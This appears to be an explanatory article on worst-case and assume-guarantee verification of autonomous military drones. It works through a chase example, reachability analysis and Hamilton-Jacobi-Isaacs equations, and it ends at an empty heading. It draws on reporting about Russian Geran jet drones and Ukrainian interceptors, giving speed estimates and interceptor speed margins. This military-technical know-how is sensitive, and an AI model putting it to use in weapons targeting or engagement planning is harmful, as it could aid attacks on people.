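# Worst-case and assume-guarantee verification against bounded opponents

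## What a worst-case guarantee claims

Worst-case verification is a family of mathematical methods for proving how a machine will behave against every opponent that stays within stated limits. The opponent is the hostile system or force whose choices the machine's designers do not control. The limits, together called the envelope, are things like how fast the opponent can fly, how long it can keep up a chase, and what it will refuse to risk. Control engineers and computer scientists developed most of these methods for milder problems, such as gusts of wind or someone else's software, whereas a military drone faces an opponent who is trying to make it fail.

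A weapon's owners have to judge it before it faces an adversary. They know their own machine, but the other side's interceptors, jammers and tactics are secret, unavailable for testing and, in some cases, do not exist yet. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, nevertheless called for "sufficient confidence" that such weapons function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. Paul Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, pointed out that the older wording was "ensure", a harder demand, but someone still has to establish that confidence under the newer wording.

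### Sampling opponents, or covering them

The usual way is to test. A team of pilots plays the enemy, the drone flies against them, and the evaluators count losses. If the drone survives 300 independent sorties, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its loss rate is below 1%, but only if those sorties are a random sample of the ones it will face in war, which they almost certainly are not. An enemy who has studied the drone looks for a tactic that works rather than picking one at random, and if nobody flew that tactic in the trials, the 1% figure does not apply to it.

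The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that live tests will probably cover a small part of the conditions of interest and may leave out complex threats. Simulation extends the data, but the guidebook adds that no validation method can confirm a simulation's accuracy in regions where live data are missing and the system's behavior may be highly nonlinear. Those conditions fairly describe a first encounter with an unknown weapon.

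The Pentagon still plans to choose autonomous systems by sampling their performance. Two officials quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* wrote in an October letter that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, and that the new systems "will not be declared ready on paper."

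A proof is made on paper, but it covers every opponent its assumptions allow, as a small example shows. A drone flies at 30 m/s and detects a faster pursuer 1,000 m away. The pursuer captures the drone if it comes within 20 m, and it can keep up the chase for 60 s. Suppose the envelope admits any pursuer with a top speed of 45 m/s or less. The drone turns directly away and flies straight. After *t* seconds, the drone is 1,000 + 30*t* metres from the pursuer's starting point, and the pursuer, whatever path it took, is at most 45*t* metres from that point. The gap between them is therefore at least 1,000 − 15*t* metres, which is still 100 m after 60 s, so the drone gets away.

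That argument covers infinitely many pursuers, including ones that weave, feint or wait and ones that no intelligence officer has imagined, which no number of sorties can do. Mathematical analysis of this kind is generally called formal methods. Where formal methods apply, the Department of Defense guidebook rates the confidence they give above any that empirical testing can supply. Most of what follows is about when they apply.

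### The order of the quantifiers

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next action from what the player has observed so far. With that word the drone's claim has a general form: there is a strategy for our system such that, for every opponent strategy in the envelope, the property holds. In symbols, with σ for our strategy, τ for the opponent's, *E* for the envelope and φ for the property:

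∃σ ∀τ ∈ *E* : φ(σ, τ)

Swapping the two quantifiers gives a similar-looking but much weaker claim: for every opponent strategy in the envelope, there is a strategy of ours that works. Suppose a drone must leave a valley with two exits, and *E* contains two opponents, one who waits in ambush at the north exit and one who waits at the south. The swapped claim is true, because the drone can escape either opponent by leaving through the exit that opponent isn't blocking. But if the drone must commit to an exit before it can see which one is blocked, no single strategy works against both opponents, and the drone may still fly into the ambush.

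*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), a paper on computing what a system must be able to assume about its environment, contains a simple example of the same problem. A system's designers may assume that the environment will eventually send one of two signals, but that assumption does not specify which one. Better sensors can fix this, because a drone that sees the ambusher in time can use a single strategy against both possible ambushers, "look, then take the other exit". Good intelligence also fixes it, by removing one ambusher from the envelope. Against a secret opponent the owners have only the sensors, so they need the claim that one strategy, fixed in advance, works against every opponent in the envelope.

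Putting our strategy first also means that the claim covers every opponent strategy in *E*, including any that an enemy designed after stealing the drone's software. In the chase, the drone would be no worse off if the pursuer knew in advance that the drone would turn and run straight.

The formula contains no probabilities, so a worst-case guarantee must hold for every opponent in the envelope *E*, however unlikely, and a single successful opponent refutes it. A refuted guarantee need not mean that the drone does badly in practice, and an engineer who asks only about the worst case may get little help from the answer. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) complain in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that the standard software for building controllers from such claims reports "unrealizable" when one opponent behavior defeats every strategy, even though a designer would rather have a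 controller that succeeds whenever success is possible.

### If the assumption holds

The result of the chase depends on several assumptions: the pursuer flies no faster than 45 m/s and gives up after 60 s, there is only one pursuer, and the drone notices it at 1,000 m and has open air ahead. The guarantee is the property proved to hold whenever these assumptions do, so the full result has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds". Misra and Chandy introduced specifications of this form in 1981, according to *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013). Later sections show how engineers choose the limits on an opponent and how they turn assumptions and guarantees into formal contracts between components.

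An if-then statement is false only when its assumption holds and its guarantee fails. If the real pursuer flies at 60 m/s, it closes the gap at 30 m/s and captures the drone after about 33 s. The proof still contains no error, because it covers only slower pursuers.

Once the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer constrains the system, which can then do much worse than narrowly miss its goal. Bloem and colleagues describe an air traffic system whose specification assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a human designer would have let one plane wait, but software generated automatically from this specification may stop serving all planes and still satisfy the specification.

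The same loophole lets a system win by making its environment break the assumption. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises victory if none of his players gets hurt, then injures one himself in the last few minutes. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives a method for finding the positions that count as won only because the system can force such a breach, and notes that this is sometimes what the designer wants. Against a real enemy, it sometimes leaves the system in danger. Suppose the drone's specification assumes that the pursuer will not enter civil airspace. A controller could satisfy the specification by luring the pursuer across the boundary. The if-then statement would then be true whatever happened next, even with the pursuer still 200 m behind the drone.

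### Vacuous guarantees

A guarantee is vacuous if it is true only because no opponent ever meets its assumptions, or only because its safe set is empty. The safe set is the set of starting states from which the system can keep its guarantee against every opponent in the envelope. A guarantee whose assumptions fail only occasionally still has some value.

A guarantee can hold vacuously if its assumptions about the opponent contradict each other. Suppose an engineer enters two intelligence estimates, one putting the pursuer's top speed at no more than 45 m/s and the other putting its minimum speed at 50 m/s. No pursuer can satisfy both, so the verification software will report that the drone always survives, and would also report that the pursuer always captures it if asked to check that instead. In chip design, an early industrial use of formal verification, researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory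 reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real fault in the design, the specification or the description of the environment.

Logical checks can catch this sort of error. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* rules out the assumption "false", which makes everything provable, and requires an assumption that some possible environment can keep. Bloem and colleagues discuss a stricter check, which swaps the two players' roles and tests whether the environment could keep the assumption whatever the system did.

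The empty safe set comes from the opposite error, an envelope that admits too many pursuers. If the envelope includes pursuers that fly at 400 m/s, the drone needs a head start of more than 22 km to survive the full minute, but its sensors reach only 1 km. The guarantee "from every safe starting state the drone survives" is still true, but no chase that begins within detection range starts from a safe state. A guarantee can also be vacuous in a way that no logical check can detect. An envelope capped at 45 m/s is consistent, and many conceivable pursuers fit it, but if every interceptor the enemy owns flies at 60 m/s, the guarantee covers none of them. Only someone who knows the enemy's inventory can identify this problem.

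### Three kinds of property

So far φ has stood for survival. People who call a weapon "verified" may mean any of three things, which depend on the opponent to very different degrees.

Own-side safety concerns what the machine must never do, such as leave its assigned area. The Department of Defense directive, for example, requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the operator's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask for further input. The assumptions behind such a guarantee are mostly about the drone's own engine, navigation and software. The opponent matters only where he can physically disturb the drone or deceive it, such as by jamming its satellite navigation.

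The chase was about surviving against an opponent. The result depends on the physical limits of the opponent's machine, above all its top speed and endurance.

Mission success is a stronger requirement still. The drone must photograph a bridge and bring the picture home, and an opponent can lay smoke over the bridge to prevent this without catching the drone. For most interesting missions, a claim of success against all opponents is false unless the envelope excludes such moves. This exclusion is often a behavioral assumption, a limit on what the opponent will choose to do.

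The properties can also conflict. The drone escapes by flying 1,800 m in a straight line. If it is confined to a square 1 km on a side, it can still survive by leaving the square, or stay inside by never taking off, but quite possibly no strategy does both. Proving separately that a strategy exists for each property does not prove that a single strategy achieves both.

### The model and the aircraft

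Every calculation above concerned a point that moves at 30 m/s and turns in no time. Nobody has built such a drone. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this gap a precise form for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls something physical. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, a property of a model *m* together with the data *x* that went into the design, from an operational guarantee G, a property of the real system *w* in the environment *e* where it operates. An assumption *A* is a condition on all four, one that could turn out true and could turn out false. The link between them is:

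(*m*, *x* satisfy Ĝ) and (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* satisfy *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* satisfy G)

A proof can establish the first bracket, but the second depends on facts about the airframe, the sensor and the enemy. Suppose the real drone needs 5 s to turn round and gains no distance during the turn. It loses 150 m of flight, which is more than its 80 m margin over the capture radius. A pursuer at 45 m/s, well inside the envelope, now catches it after about 55 s. The pursuer satisfied every assumption about the opponent, and the assumption that failed was about the drone.

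The Department of Defense guidebook describes the same gap from the testers' perspective. Model checking, one of the most common formal methods, examines a developer-made model of some aspect of the system rather than the production system itself. Most formal methods also reason with exact real numbers, while computers use approximations whose errors can build up.

Researchers seem to rarely state the assumptions about opponents that would close the gap. Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (the monitoring of a system in operation), and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more subject tags, 637 in all. Modeling accounts for 53.8% of the tags. "Environment and agents", which covers anything outside the system that disturbs or constrains it, including weather and traffic as well as anything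 hostile, accounts for 7.1%, or about 45 tags. It is part of a wider group, external constraints, that accounts for 19.0%. More than half of that group is about reliance on fixed tools such as simulators, which leaves roughly 2% of all tags for human behavior, faults and deliberate attacks combined.

Those figures probably understate how often an opponent appears in the papers. Li and colleagues warn that their tag for system abstraction may have become a catch-all, and a pursuer written into the equations of motion could easily have been tagged that way. They also say that authors may omit assumptions for lack of space. They found that the papers often leave sensing conditions unstated, even when the guarantee depends on them. That finding is more troubling for the drone, because its escape depends on noticing the pursuer at 1,000 m.

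On the guarantee side, 27% of the tags are for safety and 1% are for security, in the sense of protection against adversaries. The security figure is low partly because Li and colleagues excluded research on the security of cyber-physical systems, by what they call practical necessity, and intelligent attackers are the normal case in that research. Their count is good evidence about how engineers write down assumptions when nobody is trying to break them, but it doesn't measure how well they do so when facing an attacker.

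## Bounding an opponent: physical limits and assumed behavior

The people who prove a guarantee decide which opponent strategies it covers. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018), a paper on agents planning in environments they do not control, allows any non-empty set of environment strategies as an assumption. In practice, engineers describe the set using physical limits on what the opponent can do, such as his top speed in flight, and assumptions about what he will choose to do, such as avoid his own destruction.

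If the envelope includes opponents who do not exist, the guarantee still covers the real ones, although it may be harder to prove. Leaving out the real opponent is a worse mistake, so careful engineers err on the side of overestimating the opponent's abilities.

The fleeing drone has little room for error. Against a pursuer with top speed *v*, its lead after 60 s is 1,000 − 60(*v* − 30) metres, which is above 20 m only if *v* is below 46.3 m/s. The proof therefore still covers the real pursuer if an estimate of 45 m/s is up to about 3% too low. With the other numbers exact, the proof would also hold if either the pursuer's endurance were 65 s instead of 60 or the drone noticed the pursuer at just over 920 m instead of 1,000.

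### Estimating the physical bounds

An aircraft in level flight stops accelerating when its drag equals its thrust, which gives a top speed of

*v* = √(2*T* / (*ρ* *C* *A*))

where *T* is the thrust, *ρ* the density of the air, *A* the wing area and *C* a drag coefficient that depends on the aircraft's shape. The thrust may be no secret. Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026) cites Ukraine's military intelligence for the engine of the Geran-4, a Russian attack drone: a Chinese-made turbojet with 160 kilograms-force of thrust. The drag coefficient is harder, because someone has to work it out from photographs or wreckage. If the true drag is 20% lower than the estimate, the true top speed is 12% higher, or four times the error that the fleeing drone can absorb.

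The formula also leaves out gravity. UNN's *The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine revealed the specifications of a new modification* (2026) describes a later drone, a new version of the Geran-5, that cruises at more than 450 km/h but can reach 1,000 km/h in certain maneuvers. UNN did not name the maneuvers, but a dive is one possibility, since an aircraft that drops 3.1 km without drag speeds up from 450 to 1,000 km/h.

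Radar tracks show what an aircraft has done, which may be less than it can do. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drone Downs Jet-Powered Shahed for the First Time* gives a recorded cruising speed of 300–350 km/h for the jet-powered Geran-3. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) gives a maximum of 370 km/h, from the Ukrainian defense-technology cluster Brave1. According to The Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026), an air force spokesman said in summer 2025 that the drone could exceed 500 km/h. That is at least 35% above Brave1's maximum.

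Captured machines and documents narrow the estimates of an opponent's physical limits but do not settle them. In January 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence put the Geran-5's ceiling at 6 km (Ukrainska Pravda, *New Russian Geran-5 attack drone can fly up to 950 km*, 2026). In November, the same agency put the older version's ceiling at 5 km.

Forward acceleration depends on thrust, drag and weight. It rises as the aircraft burns fuel, so a safe bound uses the weight with nearly empty tanks. The tightest turn at speed *v* has radius *v*²/*a*, where *a* is the greatest sideways acceleration the wings and frame can bear. At three times the acceleration of gravity, a pursuer at 45 m/s turns within about 70 m, and one at 103 m/s (370 km/h) needs about 360 m. The pilot's body sets a familiar limit on *a* for a crewed fighter, but the limit for a drone has to be estimated from its structure.

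Endurance depends on speed. The January figures for the Geran-5 were a cruising speed of 450–600 km/h, about two hours of flight and a range of up to 950 km. Two hours at 600 km/h would take it 1,200 km, so it evidently can't keep up its highest cruising speed for its full endurance. An envelope that lists each maximum separately therefore includes combinations of speed and endurance that the aircraft can't achieve. The guarantee is still valid, but the designers are defending against impossible performance. They can exclude these combinations by linking speed to endurance, but the guarantee then depends on a fuel model that may be wrong.

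The link also makes it dangerous to use average speed as a bound. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026) reports that the German company Quantum Systems has a propeller-driven interceptor that gives up endurance to sprint at 600 km/h for short periods. At that speed, it would catch the fleeing drone in just over 7 s.

The opponent's sensor range limits how early he can react. Estimates of radar range are fairly insensitive to errors in the assumed power, because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance. An enemy radar with twice the assumed power can detect the same target only about 19% farther away.

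Limits on the number of units are much less reliable. In May 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence put Russia's capacity for Geran-4s and Geran-5s at up to 500 a month. By August, its estimate was around 3,000 a month, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Whether production grew that fast or the first estimate was too low, a guarantee against a fixed number of attackers would have needed a sixfold margin to still hold three months later.

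### What the opponent will choose to do

Physical bounds restrict an opponent's possible positions less and less as time passes. Researchers on self-driving cars face the same difficulty with other drivers. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) first lets another car accelerate by up to 9 m/s² in each direction, then removes motions that break traffic rules, such as a ban on passing. At that acceleration, a car shifts by 4.5 m in one second and by 112 m in five. *Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications* (2025) treats predictions from a vehicle's physical state as reliable for only about a second. Over longer periods, what drivers want and how they respond to each other matter more.

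The drone's chase lasts 60 s, after which a pursuer flying at up to 45 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of 23 km². Intelligence that lowered the estimate of his top speed to 40 m/s would shrink this area by 21%, while assuming that he stays within 10° of his original heading would shrink it by 94%. But he can break that assumption with one turn, and has a reason to if he learns of it. To fly faster, he needs a new engine, a factory and months of work, all of which leave traces.

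The most natural behavioral assumption is that the opponent will try to preserve itself, which rules out ramming. This is somewhat reasonable for crewed aircraft, although Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* described in September 2026 how Ukrainian pilots short of missiles were attacking drones with cannon, at the risk of hitting the debris. The assumption does not hold for a one-way attack drone, because its owner does not expect it back.

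Planners may also assume that an enemy will follow its known doctrine. In May 2026 Ukrainska Pravda described Russia's use of jet drones as largely experimental, with 10 to 12 launches a day, often against cities near the front. Ukrainian military data seen by Reuters show about 2,850 launches of drones in the 240–500 km/h range in August, roughly 90 a day, most heavily against Kyiv and its region.

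Planners may also assume that the enemy rationally pursues a known goal, which excludes moves that don't serve it. Danylo Shynhelskyi, of the Ukrainian foundation Come Back Alive, told Ukrainska Pravda that the Russians were still trying to find out what worked. An enemy who launches a drone to learn how the defense reacts may choose a route that makes no sense as an attack.

The assumption of no deception is harder to defend. Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia planned to build 60,000 long-range strike drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. If Russia launches them in that proportion, a defender who assumes that every incoming drone carries a warhead will be wrong about nearly half of them.

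Some of an opponent's habits are safer to assume because they result from physical limits. Jet drones slow down on long routes because full speed burns too much fuel. The JetKiller interceptor, made by the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, relies on this and strikes once the target slows (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV*). Russia could keep its drones at full speed, but only by giving up range. It gives up little on short routes, where a jet launched a few hundred kilometres from its target can fly most of the way at high speed.

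### What the opponent knows

The envelope must also specify what the opponent has seen when he acts. He might commit to a plan in advance, or watch and react after a delay. In the most demanding version, he sees each of our moves before making his own, but not our future moves.

Suppose the drone dodges at the last second instead of running. If the pursuer takes a full second to respond, the drone can move 30 m to the side, outside the 20 m capture radius. If he takes half a second, it moves only 15 m and he catches it. A guarantee that includes the dodge therefore depends on the pursuer's reaction time, which is probably secret, while a guarantee that relies only on straight-line escape does not. In models where the players take turns, the engineer makes an assumption about reaction time by choosing who moves second, and can easily do so without noticing.

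Limits on what a target can sense can change as quickly as any other limit. Borys Dolyna, who commands a Ukrainian interceptor unit, told Reuters that his crews could sometimes hit jet drones that slowed to maneuver. But he warned that Russia was already deploying onboard systems that detect approaching objects and automatically accelerate the drone. A proof that assumed the target could not detect an interceptor would no longer apply to drones with these systems, even if their top speed had not changed.

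### Physical bounds also move

Ukraine's interceptor drones show what happens when an assumed limit on an opponent's speed no longer holds. Unlike in the drone's chase, the pursuer here is the defender's own machine and the opponent is the aircraft it pursues. SkyFall launched its P1-SUN interceptor in November 2025 and claims a top speed of 310 km/h, as Bryan-Low reported in July 2026 in *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones*. The interceptor's main target was the Geran-2, Russia's version of the propeller-driven Iranian Shahed-136. The Kyiv Independent gives the Geran-2 a maximum speed of about 185 km/h, while Brave1 gives up to 250 km/h.

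An interceptor that chases from behind should be at least 25% faster than its target, according to The Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026). The P1-SUN flies at 310 km/h, so it meets that standard against targets flying at up to 248 km/h, which is almost exactly the highest estimate of the Geran-2's speed. Ukraine was soon stopping around 90% of the propeller drones.

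Russia then switched to faster aircraft. The Geran-4, which entered combat in May 2026, can fly at up to 500 km/h, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited by Janes (2026). The Geran-5 can reach 600 km/h, according to the Kyiv Independent. A 310 km/h interceptor chasing either one falls farther behind as long as the drone keeps its speed. Even the 370 km/h JetKiller meets the 25% standard only against targets flying at up to 296 km/h, just under the Geran-3's recorded cruising speed. By late September Ukraine was shooting down 57% of the jet drones, by President Zelensky's count, with help from fighter aircraft and scarce missiles. Engineers are also working on head-on interception, which doesn't require the interceptor to be faster than the drone.

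Ukraine's military intelligence called the Geran-4 a direct countermeasure to interceptor drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare expert who advises Zelensky, estimated that ordinary propeller drones are no longer worth using for Russia once the defense downs more than 70 to 80% of them. If he is right, the defense's success against propeller drones helped make its assumption about drone speed obsolete.

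There was advance warning of the change. An Iranian university unveiled the jet-powered Shahed-238 in 2023, and documents leaked by hackers the next year listed its top speed as 600 km/h. A planner who considered prototypes would have used that figure as the upper bound on speed, rather than the 250 km/h of the drones then flying in large numbers. Ukraine's economy minister nevertheless admitted in autumn 2026 that officials had not fully anticipated how quickly Russia would develop the jets.

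Even 600 km/h looks like a temporary maximum. Defense News' *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid* (2026) reports that on October 6 an air force commander projected speeds of 800–900 km/h, though Ukraine had not recorded any that high. In November, one politician said a further model could reach 1,000 km/h in some maneuvers, but NV's *Russia tests Geran-6 attack drone capable of 1,000 km/h, Ukrainian lawmaker warns* (2026) gives no other source for the figure.

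### Actions without a top speed

Engineers can measure and calculate an opponent's speed. They can also calculate the effect of jamming, up to a point, because a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If they know the transmitter's power, they can work out how much noise reaches the receiver. Deception is harder to calculate. Ukraine used to divert some Russian drones by sending them false GPS data, and it takes about as much effort to send a position that is wrong by 100 km as one that is wrong by 10 m.

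An opponent can make moves that no model of flight would include. For example, Russian drones made wide use of Starlink satellite terminals early in 2026, until Ukraine succeeded in having the terminals disabled.

Whether a cyber attack succeeds depends on flaws in the defender's own software, so there may be no measure of the attacker's strength to bound. Images crafted to mislead a drone's vision software raise a similar problem. Researchers often assume a limit on how much an attacker can alter each pixel, which makes the mathematics manageable, but an enemy using paint need not stay within that limit. If paint or an odd shape delays detection until the pursuer is 400 m away, a pursuer flying at 45 m/s catches the fleeing drone after about 25 s without exceeding any bound on speed or endurance.

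When engineers can't limit an attack, they can sometimes limit its effect. They can assume the opponent controls the satellite signal completely and prove a guarantee that doesn't rely on that signal. The new Geran-5 has a camera system that compares the ground below with stored terrain data, which is some of the equipment this would require. The proof would then depend on the camera, which an opponent can attack in other ways.

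### Inferring assumptions from data

When a proof fails, software can propose an assumption that would make it succeed, a technique called assumption mining. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* applies it to a game graph, a diagram with a point for each situation and an arrow for each possible move. The algorithm first deletes as few of the opponent's arrows as it can, then marks some of the rest as moves that the opponent must eventually make if he keeps getting the chance. Finding the smallest set of such moves is computationally hard, so the algorithm finds one that is only locally minimal. For the chase, the equivalent assumption is the 46.3 m/s speed limit, the loosest under which running straight still works.

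*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) starts from the opponent's winning strategy and generates assumptions that exclude it. Usually several assumptions would work, and the user helps by choosing which variables they may mention. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) instead isolates the part of the specification that makes it unachievable. In one example, it repairs the specification by assuming that a certain input never occurs twice in a row. If that input were an enemy missile launch, the guarantee that the system is correct would depend on the enemy never firing two missiles in a row.

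*Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) learns assumptions from examples. It separates the input signals under which a component meets its requirement from those under which it fails, then fits a formula, including its numerical limits, to the acceptable signals. All four methods identify what the designers need to be true. They can show intelligence officers which number matters, but they provide no evidence that the enemy will behave as assumed. A busy engineer may also accept a proposed assumption because it clears the error message.

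Other researchers learn the other party's limits from recorded behavior. Reachability analysis, which the next section explains, usually assumes that the other vehicle will do anything physically possible to cause a collision. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) showed that the main safety rules proposed for self-driving cars fit into this framework, so engineers can compare what each rule assumes about other drivers. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) replaces the physical limits with narrower ones that are learned from recordings and depend on the situation. The recordings contain only safe interactions. That is reasonable on a road, where hardly anyone wants to crash, but it leaves out the deliberately hostile behavior that a military system has to face.

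Statistical bounds have a related weakness, because they assume that future opponents will resemble past ones. Suppose analysts record the top speeds of *n* enemy drones, and the next one comes from the same mixture as the rest. The chance that it is faster than all of them is 1/(*n* + 1). After 10,000 propeller drones, that would be about one in 10,000. By August 2026, according to Ukraine's military intelligence, Russia was producing more jet drones than propeller-driven Geran-2s, so the mixture had changed and the estimate no longer applied. Learned predictions can miss even without an adversary. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that models trained to find the most likely motion do not guarantee the fullest coverage of the paths vehicles actually take.

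*Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) explains why records of an opponent's past behavior don't help a worst-case proof. An opponent who may do anything within his limits may also change his behavior at any moment, so the system can't predict his next move from his past ones. The paper therefore limits the opponent's memory. A machine with few internal states must eventually repeat itself, and a system that watches it can learn the pattern. No one could specify such a limit for an air force that redesigns its drones within a year.

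### A ladder of envelopes

These choices can form nested envelopes, in which each row of the table admits every opponent in the rows above it. The speeds are what a Ukrainian planner might have listed for long-range drones at the start of 2025, when the Geran-2 was still the standard model.

| Envelope | Opponents it admits | Speed limit | How a real opponent leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed tactics | Those who fly as in recorded attacks | 200 km/h | An operator tries something new |
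| Known doctrine and goals | Those who use any tactic that fits the enemy's usual methods and aims | 250 km/h | A commander changes the plan |
| Existing fleet | Those who use current machines in any way at all | 250 km/h | A factory delivers a new model |
| Foreseeable machines | Those who use anything the enemy could field during the system's service life | 600 km/h | Engineers do better than the forecast |
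| Anything physics allows | Those who use any machine that could exist | No useful limit | Not by moving faster |

The second and third rows share a speed limit, but the third drops every assumption about the enemy's intentions. A guarantee proved for one row also holds for all the rows above it, so designers want to work as far down the table as they can, but they can prove less at each step down. Official threat estimates mostly supply the third and fourth rows. The fourth row just covers a Geran-5 at 600 km/h, but not one at 1,000 km/h.

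Even the last row covers only the behavior its model can represent. A model of positions and speeds includes every possible flight path but no forged satellite signals, so the engineer has to add the opponent's power over signals, software and sensors separately.

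## Reachability analysis against a pursuing opponent

Reachability analysis uses limits on an opponent's movement to compute the starting positions from which the opponent can force a failure. All other starting positions form the safe set, from which failure can always be avoided if the opponent stays within those limits.

The method grew out of pursuit games that the mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In the best-known game, the homicidal chauffeur, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian. The car is faster but has a wide turning circle, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. Isaacs called these games differential games because both players act continuously and differential equations describe how their choices affect the motion. A game of kind ends in a win or a loss, and a game of degree ends in a number, such as the smallest distance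 between the players. Reachability analysis computes such a number and uses it to determine which player wins.

### From a chase to a number

The analysis starts from the dynamics, an equation of motion:

ẋ = *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*)

The state *x* is the list of numbers that describes the situation, and ẋ is its rate of change. At each instant, our side chooses the command *a* and the opponent chooses *b*. In the drone's chase, *x* is the pursuer's position relative to the drone, *a* is the drone's velocity and *b* is the pursuer's velocity. The envelope is the set of values that *b* may take. A pursuer with a top speed of 40 m/s may move in any direction at any speed up to that limit, and may change velocity at any instant. Physical bounds fit this form well, but a behavioral assumption fits only if engineers can restate it as a limit on the pursuer's commands.

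The failure set contains the states that count as a loss. Engineers describe it with a function *g*(*x*) that is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. For the drone, *g* is the distance to the pursuer minus the 20 m capture radius, so *g* is 80 m when the pursuer is 100 m away.

The value function *V*(*x*, *t*) is the smallest margin between time *t* and the end of the chase if both sides play as well as possible. By convention the chase ends at time 0, so the drone's chase begins at *t* = −60 s. The safe set is every state where *V*(*x*, −60) > 0, because from those states the drone can keep out of the failure set for the whole minute.

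The value has to record the smallest margin during the chase, not just the margin at the end. A pursuer who passes within 5 m of the drone after 30 s has caught it, even if he would have been 500 m away at the end. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the states from which a failure can occur at exactly the final time from those where it can occur at any time before then.

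### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The value function satisfies this equation:

*V*ₜ + min{0, *H*} = 0, where *H* = max over *a* of min over *b* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*)

At time 0 no chase remains, so the value is simply the current margin: *V*(*x*, 0) = *g*(*x*).

The gradient ∇*V* gives the slope of the value in each direction of the state, and multiplying it by the motion *f* gives the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. For each command we could choose, the inner minimum is the lowest rate the opponent can force in response, and the outer maximum is the highest of these rates. *H* is therefore the rate at which the margin changes when both sides play optimally.

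The term *V*ₜ is the rate at which the value changes with the starting time. If the opponent can cut the margin by 10 m every second, *H* is −10 and *V*ₜ must be +10, so starting the chase one second earlier reduces our side's margin by another 10 m.

The minimum with zero is needed when the drone can widen the gap, because *H* is then positive but the smallest margin of the chase is still the one at the start. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) justifies this term by giving the opponent an extra command that freezes the motion. Without that command, the equation would account only for final positions, and the drone could enter and leave the failure set before time 0 and still count as having avoided it.

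The value *V* often has kinks, where its slope jumps. This can happen when a pursuer is dead ahead and turning left is exactly as good as turning right. The equation has no ordinary solution at such a point, so mathematicians use the viscosity solution, which they can obtain by adding a small smoothing term to the equation and shrinking that term to zero. The viscosity solution is unique and continuous, so a computer can approximate it.

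### Who sees whose move

In *H*, our side commits to a command and the opponent answers it. Formally, he uses a non-anticipative strategy, a rule γ that sets his command from what our side has done up to and including the present instant. If two of our plans are identical for the first 10 s, he must respond to them identically for those 10 s. With this rule, the exact definition of the value is

*V*(*x*, *t*) = inf over γ, sup over *a*, of the minimum of *g*(*x*(*s*)) for *s* from *t* to 0

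where inf and sup are the lowest and highest results that the players can approach.

The non-anticipative version of the game gives the opponent a slight advantage, because he sees our current turn as we make it. Mitchell and colleagues considered three alternatives. If both sides fixed their commands in advance, neither could react, which is wrong for a machine with sensors. If the opponent knew our future commands, he would know too much. Letting both sides react only to the current state would be the most realistic, but it is harder to turn into an equation. The non-anticipative version gives a value that is never higher than this realistic one, so it cannot make a dangerous state look safe.

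The definition makes the stronger of the two claims in the first section, even though it chooses the opponent's strategy before our commands, because his strategy may respond to every command we give. In the valley with two exits, he can watch which way the drone turns and block that exit, so knowing his rule beforehand would not help the drone. The calculation also produces a single rule for choosing *a*, which our side can fix before it meets any opponent.

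The order of play often makes no difference. Mitchell (2004) notes in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* that it never matters when the motion is the sum of one part that depends on our command and another that depends on the opponent's. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) uses the more general Isaacs condition, under which swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves *H* unchanged. The drone's chase satisfies this condition.

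### The drone's chase solved exactly

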